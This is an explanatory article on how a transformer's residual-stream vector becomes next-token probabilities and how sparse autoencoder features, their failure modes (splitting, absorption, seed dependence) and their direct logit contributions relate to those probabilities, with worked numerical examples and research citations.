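# Sparse autoencoder features and a transformer's output probabilities

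## How does a transformer turn an internal vector into probabilities?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every item that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a 2017 design that represents text as vectors, or long lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. Those vectors determine the probabilities, but nobody can read them directly because each may hold thousands of numbers, few of which mean much on their own. Researchers have tried to interpret the vectors with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each vector from a few active entries in a large dictionary. They call these entries features and try to name them. Whether a named feature also explains a probability depends on the arithmetic between the two, the last part of which is short enough to write out in full.

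### From text to a final vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The set of all possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The number of entries in that vector is the model's width. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, according to its model card.

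From then on every token position has a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer adds two things: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. With l for the number of the layer,

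hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feed-forwardₗ

The vector h at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from there, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for a 32-layer model.

Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, in which the embeddings go straight to the output stage. This model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that depends on the rest of the context has to come from the layers. A full-sized model still has the direct path from embedding to output, as one term in a long sum.

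Two prominent open models of 2026 no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a residual stream widened into several parallel streams, which the model mixes at every layer with weights that depend on the input. Kimi K3 replaces the sum with a weighted average. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) gives both rules. If o₀ is the embedding and o₁, o₂ and so on are the later outputs, the standard stream is o₀ + o₁ + o₂ + …, and the new one is α₀o₀ + α₁o₁ + α₂o₂ + …, where the weights α add up to one and vary with the input. K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks, so each average runs over at most nine sources. In both models, an early layer's contribution no longer reaches the end with a fixed weight of one, so tracing its share of the output also requires tracking the mixing weights. Interpretability research still usually starts from the plain sum, and the formulas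 below assume it.

### From the final vector to logits

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which keeps its scale under control. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two common methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

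RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √(mean of the squared entries of h)

Here g holds one learned weight per entry and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

Next comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised vector gives one score per token, and these scores are the logits:

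z = W_U · norm(h_L)

where L is the last layer. Each logit is the dot product of one token's row with the normalised vector, so it is large when the two point in similar directions. For K3's dimensions, such a matrix has more than 1.1 billion entries. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, need only two equations for the entire path: the layer-by-layer sum above, and a softmax applied to this last product.

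Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues rearrange the computation so that every attention head and every feed-forward network has its own additive share of every logit. Much of the work on features builds on this decomposition. The normalisation complicates it by dividing by a number that depends on the whole vector. If one holds that number at its value for a given input, the shares add up exactly. But changing one component substantially also changes the divisor, and with it the share of every other component. Under RMSNorm, for example, doubling the entire final vector has practically no effect on the logits, because the divisor doubles as well.

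### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any positive or negative number. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. For a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to about 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

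Adding the same constant c to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(c) and that factor cancels in the division. *AutoTool* (2025) includes a proof of the converse: two sets of logits give the same distribution only if they differ by a constant. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) used this invariance in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtracted the same vector from every row of a model's unembedding, which shifts all the logits equally for any given activation, and the models' predictions stayed the same to within rounding error. A single token's logit therefore has no meaning in isolation, since a logit of 7 could belong to the most likely token or to a very unlikely one.

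Some models add a step between the logits and the softmax. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, passes its logits through a tanh curve that flattens extreme values. Kadav and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every logit before this step does not shift every flattened value by the same amount, so for Gemma 4 the softmax's invariance to an added constant applies only to the flattened values.

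What does carry meaning is the difference between two logits. Divide one softmax probability by another and the denominators cancel, which leaves

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

A's logit is one higher than B's, so A is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as B, whatever happens to C. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives the same relation together with a recipe for going backwards: take the logarithms of the probabilities and subtract their mean. For the example this yields 1, 0 and −1, the original logits up to a constant. (In a real model not every distribution is reachable, because the width is smaller than the vocabulary, a limit that *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) made well known.)

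Changing one logit changes every probability, even if the other logits stay the same. If something inside the model raises only C's logit, from 0 to 1, C's probability rises from 0.090 to 0.212 and A's falls from 0.665 to 0.576. The ratio of A's probability to B's is still 2.72. C's odds, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, rise by exactly a factor of e. The same increase in A's logit would have raised A's probability by 0.179, compared with 0.122 for C, so the effect of a logit change on a probability depends on that probability's starting value.

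Users and developers can also divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. This divides every difference between logits by T. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and a temperature below 1 sharpens it, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Some neurons also change the spread of the logits.

| Change to the example | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
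|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Add 5 to every logit | 7, 6, 5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Temperature 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| Raise C by 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.98 |

### Measuring spread and distance

The last column of the table shows entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

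H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for three tokens gives log 3, or about 1.10 nats. Exp(H) converts the entropy H into an effective number of options. Su uses exp(H) to count how many earlier outputs a layer effectively draws on, and it applies equally well to tokens. The A/B/C distribution has an entropy of 0.83 nats, so it is about as spread out as an even choice among 2.3 tokens.

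Cross-entropy measures how well one distribution, q, predicts outcomes that come from another, p:

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

In training, p comes from the text and puts all its weight on the token that came next, so the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that token. The example model's loss is 0.41 nats if the next token is A and 2.41 nats if it is C. Training lowers the average loss. The better of Su's two research models with 4 billion parameters averaged 2.706 nats on text held back from training, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about one in fifteen for the right token.

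KL divergence measures how far q is from p, and is zero when they are equal:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p, so it is the extra loss from predicting with q when p is the true distribution. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ. If p is the original example and q is the version with C's logit raised by one, KL(p‖q) is about 0.054 nats.

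For small changes there is a useful shortcut. Kadav and colleagues write the change in each logit as eᵢ and its probability-weighted average as ē, and get

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (eᵢ − ē)²

The divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor this estimate. For the change to C, the approximation gives 0.041 instead of 0.054, so a change of one unit is already a bit too large for it to be accurate.

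Because of this weighting by probability, a method that reproduces a model's logits more closely on average can still reproduce its probabilities worse. Kadav and colleagues compressed the unembedding of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 4 bits per weight, and compared versions that were equivalent before the rounding. With one compression method, the best version cut the KL divergence from the original model from 0.935 to 0.256 nats, even though its squared logit error, after removing any shift common to all logits, was about twice as large. Squared error fell from 35 to 13.5 among tokens with a probability of at least 1%, and rose from about 133,000 to 289,000 among tokens below one in a million, where it hardly matters.

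### Distribution, token and text

"The output" of a language model can mean the probability distribution over the next token or the single token that a program picks from that distribution. The weights and the text so far determine the distribution, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The program may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random. Kimi, for instance, ran K3's published benchmarks at temperature 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, which amounts to drawing from the unmodified distribution. In the example, a random draw gives B about a quarter of the time, while a program that always takes the most likely token never gives B and would pick the same token after the change that more than doubled C's probability.

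The remaining sense is the whole text. The program appends the chosen token, runs the model again on the longer input and repeats. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

These products shrink quickly. Ten tokens in a row that each have a probability of 0.665 make a text with a probability of about 0.017. The probability that the model gives a harmful answer, for example, is a sum over an enormous number of such texts, so it can't be calculated from a single next-token distribution.

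An activation's entries can be negative and need not sum to one, so it is not a probability distribution. An activation from a middle layer must also pass through all the later layers before the model produces probabilities. It can hold information that isn't for predicting the next token, too. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that middle layers carry concepts the model is working with that are neither copied from the input nor about to appear as the next word. A list of features could therefore describe an activation accurately without determining the probabilities. The remaining questions are how much researchers can learn about the distribution from the active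 features, and how much they can learn about the features from the distribution.

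## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into features?

A transformer's neurons can be hard to name because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward network. It computes a single number and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When this one fires, an observer can't tell which of the four set it off, so knowing that it fired explains little about the next token.

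The individual entries of the residual stream are even harder to use. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that one could apply a linear transformation to a model's word embeddings and undo it in the weights applied to them. The model would behave identically, but the entries of its embeddings would be completely different. Much the same is true of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect its 500th entry, for example, to mean anything in particular.

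### Concepts as directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on two hypotheses about how a model represents meaning. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

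Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 7,168 dimensions has room for only 7,168 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Because these angles aren't exact, the concepts interfere with each other, so when one is present, the others appear to be slightly present too.

Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off in a toy network that had to compress five numbers into two and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important numbers when all five were usually active. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two, but they interfered with each other somewhat.

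Superposition works as long as few concepts are active at once. For example, five concepts can be assigned directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the resulting vector's projections onto the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU) leaves only the first concept. But when the first and third are both active with strength 1, the projections are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same procedure leaves only the second concept, which is absent.

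Bricken and colleagues also give a reason for polysemantic neurons that doesn't depend on superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ log 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that making a model's own neurons sparser wouldn't make them readable, and that it was better to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

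### The algorithm

An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer, much wider than the activation it receives. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, save its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild them. For an activation h, the encoder computes a raw score for every feature, and a nonlinearity σ sets most of the scores to zero:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The surviving numbers f₁, f₂, … are the features' activation strengths. The decoder multiplies each by that feature's decoder direction dᵢ and adds a constant vector b:

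ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

There are more features than dimensions, so many combinations of features could produce the same activation. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the encoder approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak method partly because a more powerful algorithm might extract information that the model itself can't access, whereas an SAE has about the same structure as a feed-forward layer in the model.

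Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where λ sets the price of activity. This is an L1 penalty, meaning that it grows with the strength of each feature. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, closes a loophole: without it the SAE could shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

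The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate every active feature. Suppose an activation is exactly s times one decoder direction of length 1. If the feature's value is f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With s = 3 and λ = 1, f is 2.5 instead of 3. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active feature, regardless of its strength. With this penalty, f equals s when s² is greater than λ and zero otherwise, so in the example it would be the full 3.

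He and colleagues combine this penalty with JumpReLU, a nonlinearity that gives each feature its own learned threshold and passes scores above it unchanged. The number of active features doesn't change smoothly as a threshold moves, so ordinary gradient training can't adjust the threshold, and they have to approximate the gradient. TopK SAEs avoid penalties by keeping only the k highest scores. That fixes the number of active features in advance, even though one token may need more than another.

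| Nonlinearity | What it keeps | Sparsity term in the loss | Raw scores 3.0, 0.9, 0.4, −1.2 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive score | L1: λ times the sum of strengths | 3.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | the k highest positive scores | none | 3.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with all thresholds at 1 | scores above the threshold | L0: λ times the number of active features | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |

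### What the decomposition leaves out

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. Writing ε for the reconstruction error gives an identity that holds exactly for every activation:

h = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + ε

The equation holds for any SAE, because ε is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. Even a useless SAE satisfies it, with a large ε. The three SAEs trained by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 active features per token on average, so the error term contained up to 35% of the variance.

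The output distribution appears nowhere in the standard loss. An error of a given length costs the SAE the same whether it points in a direction that the rest of the model ignores or in one that decides between the two most likely tokens. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this: since training makes no use of a feature's effect on the output, researchers can use that effect as an independent check on the feature. The drawback is that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good predictions. When He and colleagues allowed more active features, the share of variance explained hardly changed, but the language model's own loss came closer to its original value when it ran on the reconstructions. (Some later SAEs include the output distribution in their training.)

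### Ablation and steering

The identity also shows how to change one feature and leave everything else alone. To set feature i to a chosen value c, add the difference along its decoder direction and let the later layers run on the result:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Setting c to 0 is called ablation. Some researchers set c to the feature's average strength instead, which removes only what is specific to the current text. Setting c well above its normal value is called steering. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) writes steering as h′ = h + αd, where the user picks the amount α directly. If α is negative and larger in magnitude than the feature's current strength, the feature's contribution becomes negative, which the feature could never produce itself because its strength can't be below zero.

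Both formulas start from the original h, so the bias, the other features and the reconstruction error stay unchanged. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) keep the error term because running the model on the reconstruction ĥ would change the output even before they ablated a feature. They then couldn't separate the effect of the ablation from the effect of the missing error.

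In the first of two examples in *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt slipped into Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the features by activation strength, found a Chinese-language feature near the top and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. In the second, raising a feature for classical Chinese turned the continuation of a modern story into classical prose. These are selected cases, and they concern written text, so they don't show how far any single probability moved.

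### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs to find directions that could be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct each activation. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into between 512 and 131,072 features.

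In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of these features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. When features activated strongly, an AI judge almost always rated the text as matching the proposed description. The match was looser when activations were weak, and the bridge feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks.

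Since then, SAEs have become standard, openly available tools. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a collection covering every size of its Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen models, which makes 544 SAEs by the layer counts it lists. The widest has 128,000 features for activations of 2,048 numbers. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an SAE for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire collected three billion activations for this SAE in one overnight run.

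### Splitting and absorption

Training a larger SAE doesn't settle whether the features belong to the model or to the SAE. If an SAE recovers features that the model uses, a larger one should find the same features and some more, but often it finds different ones. A "math" feature in a small SAE may be replaced by separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues consider this fairly harmless. In one SAE they examined, the split was easy to recognize because one feature was for tokens starting with a capital L and the other for tokens starting with a lowercase l.

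Chanin and colleagues found a more serious problem in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it did not activate on the token "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a different feature activated, one that responded to "short" in its various forms. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly. Ablating this feature sharply reduced the logit of the correct letter relative to the average of the other letters. Ablating it had little effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

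This is called absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, two separate features reconstruct the activation for the word "short" with a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of √2 λ, about 1.41λ. An L0 penalty, which counts active features, also falls, from two to one. In a toy dataset with four known directions, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged the two.

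The team found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. For example, the "starts with S" feature has zero strength on "short", so ablating it changes nothing, yet the model still gives S as the first letter.

### Different seeds and untrained models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and only 30% of their 131,072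 features for Llama 3 8B. Even when they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in no other.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single SAE misses many interpretable features. The model's weights and output distribution are identical in all these comparisons, but the list of active features a researcher would use to explain a prediction depends partly on the SAE's random seed. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and longer training also increased agreement. Paulo and Belrose treat the features as one of several useful ways to divide up the activations.

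A clear meaning doesn't show that the model learned anything, either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used it to judge whether the active tokens in other texts were marked correctly. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were about as good for the random versions as for the trained one. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector.

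A random network can pass this test because text is already sparse and the network preserves much of that structure. "The token is 'percent'" can accurately describe a feature even if the model has learned nothing about percentages. The random models predict the next token very badly, so their features have accurate labels without contributing to useful probabilities. But Heap and colleagues found that random models' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Their result means that a high description score doesn't prove a feature reflects learned computation, but it doesn't show that the trained models' features are spurious.

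### The case for stable features

There are also theoretical reasons to expect that an SAE can find the right directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the underlying concepts when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Actual activations, however, need dozens or hundreds of features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow many active concepts at once. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms, and prove that an SAE with m features recovers the most common ones, provided that its sparsity is set appropriately. An atom is certain to be recovered if

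pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the probability that it is active, T(m) adds up those probabilities for all atoms rarer than the m-th, and C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. At Paulo and Belrose's similarity threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a classical method for finding directions in data, the figure was at most 15%.

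Some absorbed features also came back in larger SAEs. In an SAE with 512 features, the best feature for the prefix "a" caught 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features it caught only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. With 131,072 it caught 95%, and the "ab" feature existed alongside it. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more active features. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wasn't enough to get rid of absorption, but most of their tests used SAEs with at most 65,000 features.

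These findings conflict less with the seed results than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is roughly 2,900 features, a small fraction of the largest dictionary, and in both studies the more common features tended to be more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as SAEs grew, which fits the idea that larger SAEs keep a stable set of features and add more rare ones. A more important limitation is that Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and produce no next-token probabilities. They suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

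### Reading neurons after all

Other researchers now dispute that a learned dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that around 90% of neurons have one main function when their strong positive and strong negative outputs are counted separately. Neurons that appear to mix functions often turn out to detect extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis,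 and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. An AI judge given a short description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The descriptions also work best for strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Goodfire, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

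Neurons have a mathematical advantage over SAE features because the output of a feed-forward network is exactly the sum of what its neurons add (plus a constant in some models). There is no reconstruction error, and no second network whose random seed could change the answer. But these neurons account for only one layer's feed-forward output, which is one of the terms that add up to the residual stream. An SAE represents the whole residual stream with perhaps a hundred active features, each with a direction that can be compared with the unembedding.

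## Which output tokens does a feature raise or lower directly?

Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each number is how much the feature raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation, not counting any effects through later layers. The calculation uses only weights, so researchers can do it for every feature in an SAE without running the model on any text.

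### Splitting a logit into contributions

The cleanest case is an SAE trained on the residual stream after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. In a model with RMSNorm, write s for the root mean square of the entries of h and wₜ for the unembedding row of token t. The normalisation's learned weights g are the same for every input, so one can multiply them into the row once and for all, giving uₜ = g ⊙ wₜ. The logit of token t is then (uₜ · h) / s. Substituting the SAE's identity h = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + ε gives

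zₜ = [uₜ · b + Σᵢ fᵢ aᵢ(t) + uₜ · ε] / s, with aᵢ(t) = uₜ · dᵢ

Each logit is a sum of a bias term, one contribution from every active feature and an error term. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, and aᵢ(t) is the logit weight of feature i for token t. If the weight is 0.5, the feature's strength is 6 and s is 2, the feature contributes 1.5 to the logit. (LayerNorm adds only a subtraction of the mean, which is linear, and a constant for each token.)

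The sum is exact for a given input, but only approximate as a forecast of what would happen without a feature, because the divisor then changes from s to s′. If c is the feature's contribution, the new logit is

z′ = (s / s′)(z − c)

If the logit is 10, the contribution is 0.5, and removing the feature shrinks the divisor by 2%, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The drop is smaller because the new divisor scales up the entire remaining 9.5, to 9.69.

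In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared contributions computed with a fixed divisor to the actual direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The error was 49% of the effects' average size, and zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. A single contribution can therefore be a poor forecast of the actual effect. However, they compared raw logits, so part of the 49% may be a shift common to all tokens, which wouldn't affect the probabilities.

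With an SAE at an earlier layer, the residual stream still carries each feature's contribution to the end, but the later layers add outputs of their own:

zₜ = [uₜ · b + Σᵢ fᵢ aᵢ(t) + uₜ · ε + Σₘ uₜ · oₘ] / s

Here oₘ is the output of a later layer, and s now comes from the final vector. The later layers' outputs also depend on the features, so a feature with a logit weight of zero for "Paris" can still make "Paris" more likely through its effect on a later layer. The logit weights therefore give the direct effect and only approximate the total effect, generally less well when more layers remain.

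Some models, such as Gemma 2, flatten their logits before the softmax, and logit weights describe a feature's effect before this flattening. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore uses Gemma 2's logit weights to describe the shape of the effect, and does not compare their sizes with those in other model families.

### Logits add, odds multiply

Contributions that add in the logits multiply in the odds. For two tokens A and B,

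p(B) / p(A) = K × Πᵢ exp(fᵢ [aᵢ(B) − aᵢ(A)] / s)

where K collects the bias and error terms (and those of later layers, if there are any). Each active feature multiplies the odds by its own factor, and its strength sits in the exponent. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, consider a feature that adds 1 to B's logit for each unit of strength and leaves A and C alone, with the divisor held fixed:

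| Strength of the feature | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 0 | 0.018, 0.980, 0.002 | 55 |
| 6 | 2, 7, 0 | 0.007, 0.992, 0.001 | 148 |

At strength 1 the feature multiplies the odds by 2.72, and at strength 5 by 2.72 to the fifth power, or about 148. This may partly explain why weak activations tend to fit a feature's label less well, since they have much less influence on the choice between tokens. The effect on B's probability also depends on how high that probability already is. The first unit of strength adds 0.22, while the step from 5 to 6 adds only 0.013, because B's probability is already close to 1. If A's logit had started at 10, the first unit would have raised B's probability only from about 0.0001 to 0.0003.

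A feature has no fixed share of a token's probability. Suppose two identical features each add 3 to token B's logit, and together they raise B's probability from 0.245 to 0.992. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability by 0.62, and the other raises it by 0.13. Each adds 3 to the logit in either order.

A probability can be divided exactly among components, but only after choosing an order for them. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) does this for layers. It applies the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax to the activation at each of several chosen layers, and credits each layer with the change in probability since the previous chosen layer, so the credits add up to the total change. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about the capital of Vietnam, layer 12 got 0.96 of the probability of the word "capital", and layer 14 got −0.08. But layer 12 was the earliest layer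 included, so its credit also covers everything before it. Nguyen acknowledges that the values depend on which layers are chosen and leave out each layer's effects through later layers.

For these reasons, many researchers measure effects by the difference between two logits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this measure for a task where a model must choose between two names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2 Medium where a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a sudden jump in probability. After layer 18, the probability is nearly flat because it has little room to rise. A researcher looking only at probabilities would overestimate the importance of layer 17.

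### What the logit weights look like

Bricken and colleagues computed logit weights for the features of their one-layer model and shifted each feature's weights so that the median was zero. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, most tokens had weights clustered around zero. A much smaller cluster, with weights far above zero, consisted mainly of Arabic characters and fragments of them.

They suspected that the large central hump was mostly noise, because superposition prevents a model from giving a feature a weight of exactly zero for every unrelated token. When they found the matching feature in a second model trained from a different random seed, the Arabic tokens again had high weights, but the weights in the hump were largely unrelated between the two models. A small positive weight on some random token is therefore poor evidence that the feature's role is to predict that token.

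Large logit weights can also mislead. The feature may be too weak to matter, or it may fire only where other features have already made its tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues checked by ablating the Arabic feature on real text. The model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. This was an easy case for logit weights, though, because the model had no layers after the feature.

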